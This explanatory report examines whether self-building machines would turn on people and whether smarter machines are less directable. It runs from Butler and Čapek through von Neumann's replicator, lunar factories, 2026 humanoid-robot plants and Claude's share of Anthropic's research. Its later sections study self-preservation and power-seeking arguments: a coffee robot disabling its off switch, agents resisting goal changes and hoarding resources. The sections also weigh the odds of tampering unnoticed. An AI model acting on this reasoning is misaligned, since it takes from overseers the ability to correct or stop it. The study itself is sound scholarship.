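# Would Robots That Build Robots Be Hostile to Humans, and Would Greater Intelligence Make Them Less Useful?

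## The two questions and where they come from

For more than 150 years, people have asked whether machines might reproduce without human help and act against the people who first made them. A second question is whether greater intelligence makes a machine more useful to its owner, or so hard to direct that it becomes less useful. Both questions now belong to the study of artificial intelligence and its risks, but writers raised them long before electronic computers existed.

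The two questions go together because each concerns a limit that keeps machines under control. The first limit is on numbers. A factory makes only as many lathes as its owner orders, but a machine that could copy itself, and whose copies could do the same, would escape that limit. If copying took a month and every machine kept copying, one machine would become 4,096 in a year and nearly 17 million in two, as long as materials and energy held out. The second limit is supervision. A simple machine jams or does damage when something unexpected happens, so a person has to stay near it, and there are only so many people. An intelligent machine can cope by itself, so anyone who wants a million robots needs intelligent ones. If intelligence also makes robots harder to direct, the owner ends up with many machines that nobody can reliably stop.

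Still, the two questions could have different answers. Machines with almost no intelligence could do great harm if there were enough of them, and a single brilliant machine could refuse all its work without hurting anybody.

### What the words mean

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts. This report uses "physical robot" where a body matters and "AI system" for software alone. Nemenyi, in *Robot Makes Free* (2023), says the word "robot" entered English on 9 October 1922, when a Czech play opened on Broadway, and traces it to a root meaning drudgery or forced labour. He also draws a definition from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Under this definition, an automatic machine moves by itself but cannot choose its own ends, so somebody has to set them.

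An agent is a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal. The goal may come from someone else, as when a driver enters a destination and the navigation device picks the route. So a robot in Nemenyi's sense can be an agent. Much of the dispute about hostile machines is about whether choosing the steps is enough by itself to cause trouble.

Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals across many settings. A program that plays chess superbly but does nothing else has little of it. The definition doesn't specify which goals a machine has, so a very intelligent machine could have admirable or foolish ones.

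An agent's principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts. Usefulness is the value a machine gives its principal, minus the harm it does and the resources spent supervising it. Directability is how reliably the principal can set, correct and stop what the machine does. Something can be easy to direct but not very useful, like a kitchen timer. A surgeon is very useful to a patient who can hardly direct the operation. So even if more intelligent machines turn out to be less directable, showing that they are less useful requires a further argument.

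### Three senses of hostility

Machines could in principle be hostile to humans through ill will, a conflict of goals, or indifference. A dismissed employee who scratches the manager's car acts from ill will, because he wants to do harm. Two farmers who draw on the same stream in a dry summer have a conflict of goals, because each takes water the other needs, though they may be good friends. A farmer who kills young hares while mowing a hayfield shows indifference, because he wants the hay and has not thought about the hares. An argument against one of these kinds of hostility may not rule out the others.

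An early exchange about computers shows how easily the senses get mixed. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The unsold bottles bankrupt the owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Arthur Samuel, a computing expert at IBM, replied that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what has been put in (his words are reprinted in the newsletter Pessimists Archive). That is a fair answer to anyone who fears ill will, but it doesn't address Wiener's example, in which the factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what it was programmed to do.

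### Samuel Butler's machines

Samuel Butler, later a novelist, was living in Canterbury, New Zealand, when the Christchurch newspaper The Press published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863, under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life with its own lines of descent, from the lever to the engines of a great steamship, and from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century to the pocket watch. He suggests that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He also argues that people are giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that this power will do for machines what intellect has done for humans. He predicts that humans will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

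In the future Butler imagines, machines feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition. He expects them to treat people kindly because they need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, build new machines. He half admits that this need could end, since he says machines depend on people to continue their species only until they develop reproductive organs of their own, and that people have every interest in helping them do so. A machine that could copy itself would remove the main reason he gives for expecting kindness.

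Butler ends by demanding the destruction of every machine. This seems to contradict his promise that the machines would treat humans well, and his tone is mock-solemn enough that he may not have minded. But he can also be read consistently, as objecting to humans losing the upper hand however gentle their new masters are. In his view, that loss doesn't require a revolt. More people spend their working lives tending machines every day, and he takes any protest that society can no longer do without machines as proof that the servitude has begun.

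In a later preface to his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler said the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. By his own account, he rewrote and enlarged it in 1865. In the novel it becomes *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise by a writer of the imaginary country of Erewhon. This writer grants that existing machines are harmless in themselves, but he is so alarmed by how fast machines change compared with animals and plants that he would destroy the more advanced ones now. Unlike the letter, which expresses faith in the virtue of machines, he doubts that it will ever be safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense. One of his examples is a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots to the window and, he imagines, resolves to overshadow one neighbour and undermine another. The example shows a conflict of goals in its simplest form, because the potato has neither a brain nor a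 grudge against its neighbours.

In *Erewhon*, Butler answers the objection that machines cannot breed by arguing that anything that can systematically produce another machine has a reproductive system, and that machines already help produce nearly all machines. He adds that offspring need not resemble their parent, since a butterfly's egg becomes a caterpillar. But he concedes that machines so far have only "the germ" of true reproduction.

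Butler conflates self-copying with successor-building. In self-copying, a machine or program makes a working copy of itself that can do the same. In successor-building, a machine helps to design or make a different machine, usually a more capable one. The machine tools of his day did some successor-building but no self-copying, and they needed people to draw the plans, bring the iron and put the parts together.

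Humans also depend on machines. Astronomers rely on the telescope, which the chapter *The Machines* calls the "seeing-engine", for everything they know of the moon's scenery. Butler wonders whether man might end up as a parasite on the machines, an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". He argues throughout by analogy and extrapolation. He makes a good case that machines could displace people without malice or any plan of conquest, but he never explains how a machine that regulates its own speed would come to pursue its own ends.

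### Čapek's Robots

Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in 1920, and it opened in Prague early the next year. The play, cited here in Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's English version (Čapek, 1923), is set in an island factory that makes artificial workers of flesh rather than metal. Young Rossum, the engineer behind the business, asked what a worker could do without. Playing the piano, going for walks and feeling happy don't help a man weave or count, so Rossum left them out. He thought the best worker was the cheapest, the one with the fewest needs.

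The resulting Robots are highly intelligent and want nothing. Domin, the general manager, proposes to have his typist Sulla cut open to prove to a visitor that she is a Robot. Sulla does not object, since she would merely "cease to move". A Robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and replaces two and a half workmen.

Up to this point intelligence and obedience are compatible, because nothing in a Robot conflicts with its orders. The simplification does have drawbacks. Robots have no sense of taste, so the managers cook their own lunch. They will not stop work until a whistle blows, and they let machinery break their fingers because it does not hurt. Dr Gall, who heads the physiological department, is therefore giving them pain nerves, since a little inner life makes them a better industrial product.

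Ten years later Gall has gone further. The visitor, Helena, has married Domin and persuaded Gall to make some Robots more human, hoping they will then understand people and not hate them. He has altered the "irritability" of a few hundred. One of them, Radius, has a better brain than the rest, and Helena has put him in the library so he can read everything. He smashes statues, refuses to work and declares that he wants to be master over people. Radius is both the cleverest Robot and the worst servant. Wiener later described this difficulty in terms of slaves, saying that masters want them to be both intelligent and subservient. But the play does not show that Radius's intelligence is the cause, since Gall changed his temper along with his brain. Another of Gall's special Robots, a girl he modelled on Helena, is also no good for work, and he calls her stupid.

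Radius leads a worldwide revolt, and the besieged managers argue over its cause. Gall blames his own alterations to the Robots. Busman, who runs the business side, rejects this because he calculates that there is only one altered Robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames "the number" of Robots instead. He says Robots were bound to become stronger than people some day, and customer demand, which no manager controlled, brought that day closer. By the time of the revolt, Robots outnumber humans by at least a thousand to one.

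Čapek gives each man some support. Ordinary Robots were already throwing down their tools and gnashing their teeth in the first act, years before Gall began his changes, which supports Busman. But the leader of the revolt is one of the Robots Gall changed. The revolt probably needed both hundreds of millions of Robots and discontent among them, so it bears on both the question about copying and the question about intelligence.

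In the revolt, the Robots act from ill will, and they issue a manifesto declaring man an enemy and ordering Robots to kill everyone. But a good deal of the harm comes earlier, from Robots obeying orders. Governments have bought Robots as soldiers, and a newspaper reports that these soldiers have killed over seven hundred thousand citizens in occupied territory, apparently on their commander's orders, as Helena supposes. Those Robots were fully directable, but directability protects the person who gives the orders, and it protects other people only if that person means them well.

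The Robots in R.U.R., the play that introduced the word, work in the factory that makes them but cannot reproduce without old Rossum's written formula, which the managers keep in a strongbox. Domin expects the Robots to submit once they learn that they cannot make themselves. This is Butler's argument from dependence, and it fails here because dependence restrains an agent only if the agent knows about it and cares about what happens next. Helena has burnt the manuscript, and the Robots kill every human but one before they discover what they have lost. A year later they are dying by the million, with nothing to replace them.

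The play should be read as a work about people rather than a forecast about machinery. An online introduction to *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes Čapek's reply to critics who had read it in much that way, that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". Nemenyi points to a story Čapek wrote with his brother Josef in 1911, in which an employer sets out to remove his workers' souls so that they will turn like wheels. Nemenyi reads the Robots as people whom industry and the First World War had treated in that way.

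### Kinds of evidence

A satirical letter and a play can show that an outcome is conceivable, but judging how likely it is takes other evidence. Engineering studies and working factories show how much of its own construction a machine can carry out, and where people still have to supply parts, energy or knowledge. They don't show what a machine would do with that ability. Philosophers have tried to answer that question from the nature of goals, and others from the way natural selection acts on anything that copies itself. These arguments can be valid even if no actual machine meets their premises. Mathematical models of obedience have a milder form of the same problem. A proof can give the exact conditions under which a more intelligent machine is less useful to the person it serves, but researchers still have to find out whether those conditions hold.

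Controlled tests of AI systems provide firmer evidence. Researchers can measure a system's capability, meaning what it can do when told to, and its propensity, meaning what it does unasked. A program that copies itself on instruction has shown only capability. Researchers test propensity in settings they have built, and a system may behave differently outside them. The record of systems in ordinary use avoids that problem, but it covers only the machines that people have so far chosen to deploy, and it depends on someone noticing and reporting what went wrong.

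## What it takes for a machine to build a machine, and what is done now

Butler counted ordinary machine tools as reproducing, but it is harder for a machine to make a working copy of itself, and some people have argued that this is logically impossible. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, collects the objections. One is that machines can only make things less complex than themselves, as an assembly line makes cars but no number of cars could build an assembly line. Another is that a machine needs a description of itself to work from. Since the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end.

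### Von Neumann's scheme

The mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in the late 1940s. He imagined a machine surrounded by an unlimited supply of spare parts. The machine has three units and a tape that holds a written description. The constructor reads a description and builds whatever machine it describes. The copier duplicates a tape without interpreting it. The controller determines when the other two act. None of these units can reproduce by itself.

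Now suppose the tape describes a machine that consists of exactly a constructor, a copier and a controller. Reproduction takes three steps:

1. The controller starts the copier, which turns the one tape into three.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which picks up parts, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones as the tape directs. It uses up one tape in doing so. The result is a second constructor, copier and controller, but with no tape.
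3. The controller fixes one of the two remaining tapes to the new machine and lets it go. The old machine keeps the other, so both can now repeat the process.

The solution is to use the same tape in two ways, as *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains. The constructor follows the tape as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The tape therefore doesn't have to describe itself, just as a photocopier can copy its own repair manual without the manual containing a picture of itself. Living cells use DNA in much the same two ways, and the NASA team thought the scheme's logic was very close to that of living organisms.

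The scheme also deals with the objection about complexity. If the tape describes a fourth unit, say a lathe, every descendant comes with a lathe. If a copying error changes the part of the tape about the lathe, later generations inherit the change. An error in the part about the constructor will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some level of complexity can make only simpler machines, but those above it can make machines as complex as themselves or more so. He left largely open whether a line of such machines would get better over time.

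He worked this version out only informally. His proof concerns an idealised checkerboard on which every square is in one of 29 states and responds only to its neighbours. It shows that self-copying involves no contradiction, but it does not show that anyone can build a self-copying machine out of steel.

In this scheme, the machine doesn't need to understand what it is doing or want anything. It follows its tape as a music box follows the pins on its drum. A machine can therefore copy itself without being intelligent, and its ability to do so doesn't show whether it would be hostile. The same constructor can build something different if it is given a different tape, so whoever writes the tape decides whether it builds a copy of itself or a successor.

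### Closure

Von Neumann's machine is given its parts, so how much work it does to copy itself depends on what counts as a part. The NASA team considered a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. It reproduces in a sense, but someone else has done nearly all the work. Closure is the share of its own parts, energy and information that a self-copying system can supply without outside help.

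The three shares can differ widely. A factory on the Moon might have all the sunlight and rock it needs but still depend on engineers on Earth for every decision. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a strict standard of close to 100% closure in matter, energy and information, which requires the factory to make all its components and all the tools that make them.

The NASA team wanted a lunar factory because keeping human workers on the Moon is expensive and dangerous. Any factory eventually wears out or runs out of ore, and then people have to build another. A factory that could build its own replacement would avoid this. The team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" that would use only local materials and established processing methods, grow into a full factory and then make further seeds. People would control the factories remotely and could redesign each new one as needs changed.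 Freitas (1981) argued that existing automation already made such a design feasible.

The team assumed the figure of 100 tonnes rather than deriving it from a finished design. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, they chose it partly because NASA could credibly expect to launch that much. If the factory's computer could not run things alone, the team's fallback was to have it relay commands from workers on Earth. The factory would then copy its own structure while people supplied much of the information.

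Electronics are the hardest parts for a self-replicating factory to make for itself. Computer chips weigh almost nothing, but the equipment that makes them is heavy and intricate. A designer can therefore get most of the way to full closure fairly cheaply by importing the chips, but each new factory will need more of them.

A 100-tonne factory with 95% closure by mass needs 5 tonnes of imports for each copy. Growing from one factory to 1,024 takes ten doublings, or 1,023 new factories, which need 5,115 tonnes of imports. If *M* is the mass of a factory, *c* its closure and *N* the final number of factories, the imports come to (1 − *c*) × *M* × (*N* − 1). The last doubling takes 2,560 tonnes, slightly more than all the earlier ones together. With 99% closure, the total would be 1,023 tonnes. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) gives a ratio of about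 four tonnes in low Earth orbit for every tonne landed near the lunar pole. At that ratio, landing the imports needed at 95% closure would take roughly 20,500 tonnes in orbit, or 205 flights of a rocket that lifts 100 tonnes.

Whoever controls the imports can limit or stop the growth. A supplier who ships 50 tonnes a year allows ten new factories a year, however many already exist. Cutting off imports wouldn't stop factories that are already running, unless they need imported spares. It would also fail to stop growth if the factories had built up a stockpile or another supplier were willing to sell. But it doesn't depend on the machines' goals, so it would work as well against a hostile factory as against a careless one.

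### A plan that gives up the control

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, found that without full closure the mass of those imports that Earth has to launch grows exponentially along with the industry, and that within a few decades even the chips become too expensive to send. They also wanted to avoid landing 100 tonnes at the start.

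They propose starting with equipment that cannot copy itself. The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, a metals refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots for assembly. Using lunar soil, it makes a cruder generation of machines, two and a half times as heavy because the alloys are poor. Each generation after that is somewhat better than the last. They compare the process to working back up from the machines of the 1700s to those of the 2000s. Earth supplies the electronics that the machines can't yet make. The third generation makes 90% of the electronics for the next, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them.

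Each generation builds something different from itself, so this is successor-building, and the paper deliberately avoids the word "self-replicator". According to the paper, not every site needs to make everything. One laboratory on the Moon could make the chips for all the others.

They modelled the plan in a spreadsheet and reported two main cases. If the machines build as fast as they can, Earth launches 41 tonnes in total, and the result is about 40,000 tonnes of industry and as many as 100,000 humanoid robots. If the machines work at half that rate, Earth launches 12 tonnes over about 20 years, and the result is 156 tonnes of industry and 60 robots. Clark, in *Import AI 480*, roughly estimates from list prices for SpaceX's Starship rocket that getting those 12 to 41 tonnes to the Moon would cost $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion.

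These results depend heavily on the speed of the 3D printers. The main cases assume half a kilogram an hour, but the commercial printers the authors knew of produced 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, a generation could need ten years to make the next one, and machines would break down during that time. The authors suggest casting parts in moulds to go faster. They call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the machines and paying people to operate them from Earth. The quantities are consistent if the machines, which do not exist yet, work as described.

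In the slower case, the industry stays at around 100 tonnes until it reaches full closure, then grows exponentially. Metzger and colleagues find this figure somewhat encouraging because the NASA team also arrived at 100 tonnes. But the NASA team chose its figure partly with rockets in mind, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Holding back growth until closure makes economic sense, because growth is expensive only while Earth has to supply part of it. But it also means that fast growth begins just when Earth's suppliers lose the power to stop it, and human supervision mostly ends at about the same time. In the plan, operators on Earth steer the early robots by remote control, despite a delay of about two and a half seconds. The robots then become steadily more autonomous, because the number of operators would otherwise have to grow with the number of robots, and because remote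 control does not work at the distance of the asteroid belt. The fifth generation works under loose supervision and the sixth under almost none. The plan was shaped mainly by concern about launch costs, but it removes both of the limits described in the previous section, on numbers and on supervision.

The plan does not need very clever machines. The paper uses a scale from the roboticist Hans Moravec, on which robots rise from insect level through lizard, mouse and monkey to human. It says that mouse level, at which a robot learns from simple success and failure, would be enough by the time the lunar industry can sustain itself. Following Moravec, the paper predicted that robots would reach this level by 2030. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that AI is already around monkey level and approaching human level. If he is right, the machines' intelligence is no longer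 the obstacle to such a plan, though the factories of 2026 suggest that their bodies may be.

### Factories where robots help make robots

On 12 September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a humanoid robot plant in the southern city of Liuzhou. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) reported that the plant can make 10,000 robots a year, with one coming off the line every ten minutes. The company's slogan for the plant is "robots build robots", and the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita wrote that machines were entering a cycle of self-copying.

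Cruzr robots do more modest work, loading and unloading pallets and carrying materials, according to *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026), which draws on UBTECH's announcement. Final assembly relies on other equipment, including robot arms, power-assisted lifting gear, driverless carts and work tables that rotate 360 degrees. A humanoid robot contains more than 2,000 screws, and the arms help human workers drive them, according to *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*. Mixnews, a Latvian news site, notes that people and machines work side by side in the plant, and that UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do by themselves.

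The plant makes both Cruzr and Walker S robots, so a Cruzr may well carry parts for another Cruzr. That is closer to the robot with the fuse than to von Neumann's machine. Outside suppliers make the gears, actuators and sensors, and a UBTECH vice-president credits China's supplier base for the speed of production. *Представлен UBTech Walker S3* (2026) puts the share of localised components in the company's newest model at more than 93%, but a high share of Chinese parts does not amount to closure, because the plant still has to buy them.

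The robots made in Liuzhou also do not build more plants like it. A self-copying factory would become two factories, then four. At full capacity, UBTECH's plant makes 10,000 robots in its first year and 10,000 in its second. Output grows only if people put up another building and pay for it.

The planned pace is fairly modest. Finishing ten thousand robots at one every ten minutes would take about 1,667 hours, or 208 eight-hour days, which is roughly a year's work for one daily shift. (Exame's *Tudo o que se sabe sobre a fábrica chinesa* (2026) gives the same number of hours but refers to two shifts.) Each robot spends far longer than ten minutes in the plant. Testing alone takes more than four hours, so at full pace at least 24 robots would be under test at any moment.

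Sales are far behind capacity, so customer demand sets the number of robots, as in Čapek's play. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, up from 45 a year earlier, according to *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm*, and it made a loss. The new line could make that many in about four weeks of single shifts. UBTECH's announcements give the plant's capacity, and Mixnews cautions that only sustained operation will confirm the figure. Before the plant opened, the company took about six months to make its first thousand Walker S2 robots in Liuzhou, reaching that total in December 2025, according to GeekWeek's *Jeden robot co 10 minut. Chiny uruchomiły fabrykę, która produkuje je masowo*. Another Chinese maker, AgiBot, says in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* that it had made 20,000 robots in total by September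 2026.

The carmaker XPeng started a line for its humanoid robot IRON in Guangzhou on 8 September. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) describes the first IRON walking off the line by itself after automated final assembly. XPeng says it has automated more than 80% of the line's core manufacturing processes. The figure covers only the processes XPeng regards as core on this line, so it excludes its suppliers' work. The automation may not involve humanoid robots, since most automation in car factories consists of fixed machines. IRON will first work in XPeng's shops and industrial parks, greeting customers and showing visitors round.

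XPeng did not reveal the line's output at the time, according to Engadget's *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled*. The company has since moved the start of mass production from the end of 2026 to January 2027, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). The line is reportedly designed to build one robot every two and a half minutes, but the source, Faisal's *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (2026), is not strong. XPeng's chairman, He Xiaopeng, admits that the robot's hands are still at an early stage and that for now it is best at stable, repetitive tasks. He also says that nearly 10,000 people from the car division are supporting its development. Those people belong in any estimate of closure because they supply most of the information that goes into an IRON.

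Hands are a difficulty elsewhere too. At the Munich factory of Agile Robots, robots assemble other robots, but Koetsier (2026), in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*, found that people still do the trickiest parts, including the hands and final assembly. A humanoid robot needs good hands to build other humanoids, and hands are among the hardest parts to make. Better hands would therefore raise closure, because robots could do more of the assembly, including that of the hands themselves. For now, production at all three companies depends on people, who can halt it by stopping work.

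### Software that helps build its successor

Software avoids most of the trouble with parts because a program can duplicate a file in seconds. Researchers have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves onto other computers. Building a better AI system, unlike copying an existing one, requires new code, experiments, and judgement about which experiments are worth running. AI systems now do part of this work.

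The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI systems. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its working software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

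Both figures come from the company itself. The first is a share of code, which is a poor measure of who decides what. An architect's assistant may draw four-fifths of the lines on a plan while the architect decides where every wall goes. Claude also writes code easily, so its share can rise because it writes more than a person would for the same purpose.

The figure for research is more relevant to the question, since leading a piece of work involves choosing the steps. But Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each task. If those models overrate Claude's role, the 26% is too high. A constant bias would not easily explain a rise from under 1% in six months, though a change in how the models rate tasks might. Neither figure measures how much faster the research went. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and still contribute much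 less than a quarter of the progress, if people kept the most important tasks.

In terms of closure, Claude still depends heavily on outsiders for matter and energy. Its successors run on chips that other companies make, in data centres that people build and power. Anyone who can withhold chips or electricity can slow the process, as the supplier in the lunar example can. The share of the information that people supply, however, has changed quickly, according to Anthropic's figures.

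This share matters for control in a way that screws and gears do not, because a researcher who hands over the choice of experiments also gives up some of the knowledge needed to judge the results. When a robot arm drives the screws, a worker can still inspect the finished joint. Von Neumann's tape was a complete design that somebody could in principle read and correct. But the code for a modern AI system mostly specifies how to train it, and the system's behaviour emerges from the training, so reading every line that Claude wrote would not be enough to know what its successor will do.

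## Arguments from goals: conflict without ill will

Von Neumann's machine copies itself without wanting anything, so anyone who expects machines to turn on people has to explain where the motive would come from. The best-known explanation is that a goal can give a machine a reason to harm people, even if it feels no hatred or anything else. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. The robot needs no built-in survival instinct for this, and Russell calls the Hollywood idea of spontaneously evil machines silly.

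The general argument runs as follows:

1. A machine can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so making it cleverer does not give it a good goal.
2. Whatever its final goal, a machine is usually more likely to achieve it by staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged and gaining resources.
3. People use many of the same resources, and they can switch the machine off or change its goal.
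4. Therefore a capable machine with an ill-chosen goal has a reason to act against people.

A machine has a reason to do something, as the term is used here, if doing it raises the chance of achieving its goal, though it may have stronger reasons not to. An ill-chosen goal leaves out something people care about, as an order for coffee leaves out the safety of bystanders. The resulting hostility is a conflict of goals, or indifference if the machine gives people no weight.

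### The premises

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) named the first premise the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent axes on a graph. An agent could be highly intelligent and want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

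Bostrom argues that even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. His thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely or that intelligent machines will be hostile. If designers succeed in giving a machine the goal they intended, more intelligence makes it better at pursuing that goal, and so more useful to them.

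The second premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals. Omohundro (2008) argued for it with the example of a robot built to play chess. He wrote that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that it would resist being made to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge, and he points out that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, though doing so helps with most of their plans.

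Even a modest goal can lead a machine to seek a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again in case it had miscounted, then build better instruments and count once more. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the machine and it has nothing else to do, it never has a reason to stop checking.

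*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by the Dutch project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves its programmers defined. The program can't decide to guard its power cable, since no sequence of chess moves does that. This is correct for an ordinary chess program, however much computing power it has. But the objection doesn't cover a robot that plans its way through a building full of people and switches, as Russell's robot must do to fetch the coffee.

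### From having a reason to acting on it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects that the argument conflates claims of very different strength. Even if power helps with most goals, it doesn't follow that machines would pursue it, and it is a much larger step to claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that neither the informal nor the mathematical arguments show that machines would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

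Whether a machine with only one goal would tamper with its off switch also depends on the risk of getting caught. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will switch the coffee robot off on its way. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 98% of the time. Tampering removes that risk but adds a 10% chance that someone notices and stops the robot for good, so it would succeed 90% of the time. A more skilful robot, with a 1% chance of getting caught, would succeed 99% of the time by tampering. So a badly chosen goal that is harmless in a clumsy machine can be dangerous in a more capable one.

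Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) describes a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be foolish for the machine to hoard resources or improve its own mind first, because that would delay the delivery. If the coffee robot also had to be quick, it would still have a reason to guard its off switch, but it would have a reason not to spend a long time taking over the world first.

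### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put instrumental convergence into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which the world is in one of a fixed list of states and the agent's actions affect which state comes next. A reward function, which gives each state a number, represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. The power of a state is roughly how much reward an agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

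A simpler example than theirs shows how the theorem works. A robot in a hall can switch itself off permanently, or it can enter a corridor and from there settle permanently in the kitchen or the workshop. Suppose each of these three final states has a random reward between 0 and 1, and only the long-run reward counts. Switching off yields an average reward of 1/2. Entering the corridor lets the robot choose the better of two rooms, which yields an average of 2/3, so the corridor gives it more power. Each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so entering the corridor is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. With 99 rooms instead of two, it would be optimal for 99% of them.

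The result comes from a symmetry among reward functions, so it doesn't depend on random numbers. If being off is best under some reward function, swapping the reward for being off with the kitchen's makes the kitchen best, and swapping it with the workshop's makes the workshop best. Every goal that favours switching off therefore has two counterparts that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that symmetries of this kind make power-seeking optimal for most reward functions, and they find such symmetries in many environments where someone can shut down or destroy the agent.

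The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally, which no real machine does, though a chapter of Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. The theorem also requires the agent to care about the future. If the robot in the hall valued only its next state, it would compare being off with being in the corridor, and the odds would be even. "Most" means most of the reward functions produced by shuffling the rewards among the states, but designers don't pick goals that way. A designer could, for example, give the off state the highest reward, and the robot would switch itself off.

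There are also no people in the hall. Power in the theorem means having options, and the robot gains options without taking any from anyone. This leads to conflict only when combined with the premise about shared resources and off switches.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow tests the argument by granting much of it. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, with no bias towards any outcome. If Sia faces a one-off decision between two acts with different consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, she is as likely to prefer taking up gardening to exterminating humanity as the reverse.

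He does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, and in a series of decisions she tends to choose steps that give her more choices later. In many simple cases she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

The even odds apply to pairs of complete plans, so they don't contradict Turner and colleagues. In the hall, pressing the switch is as likely to be better than settling in the kitchen as it is to be worse. Walking on is still the best first step two times in three, because two of the three plans begin that way. Gallow accepts this reasoning, which is why he finds a bias towards later choices. But he denies that having more choices is the same as staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian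 roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with playing roulette, so a bias towards later choices makes her more likely to play.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they hardly ever choose either. In reply to critics, Gallow has said that objections should target how he spreads probability over desires, and that anyone who rejects his distribution should propose another.

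Both analyses probably assume the wrong distribution of goals for real machines, because companies train machines for a purpose, and that training makes some goals far more likely than others. Gallow mentions this concern but sets it aside for the sake of argument. His result weakens the claim that catastrophe is the default for a superintelligence with arbitrary goals, but it has little bearing on a machine trained to pursue ambitious, long-term aims. Such a machine may find survival and money useful in nearly every situation.

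Keeping the goal unchanged does best in his test. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will make her take the first prize. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever prize she prefers. If she values the three possible outcomes independently and on the same scale, keeping her desires is better two times in three, for the same reason that the robot usually walks on.

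*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a 2025 paper by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to pursue a goal it has. That may be right about rationality, but a machine that ranks plans by how many paperclips they will produce will still give a low rank to a plan in which it stops caring about paperclips.

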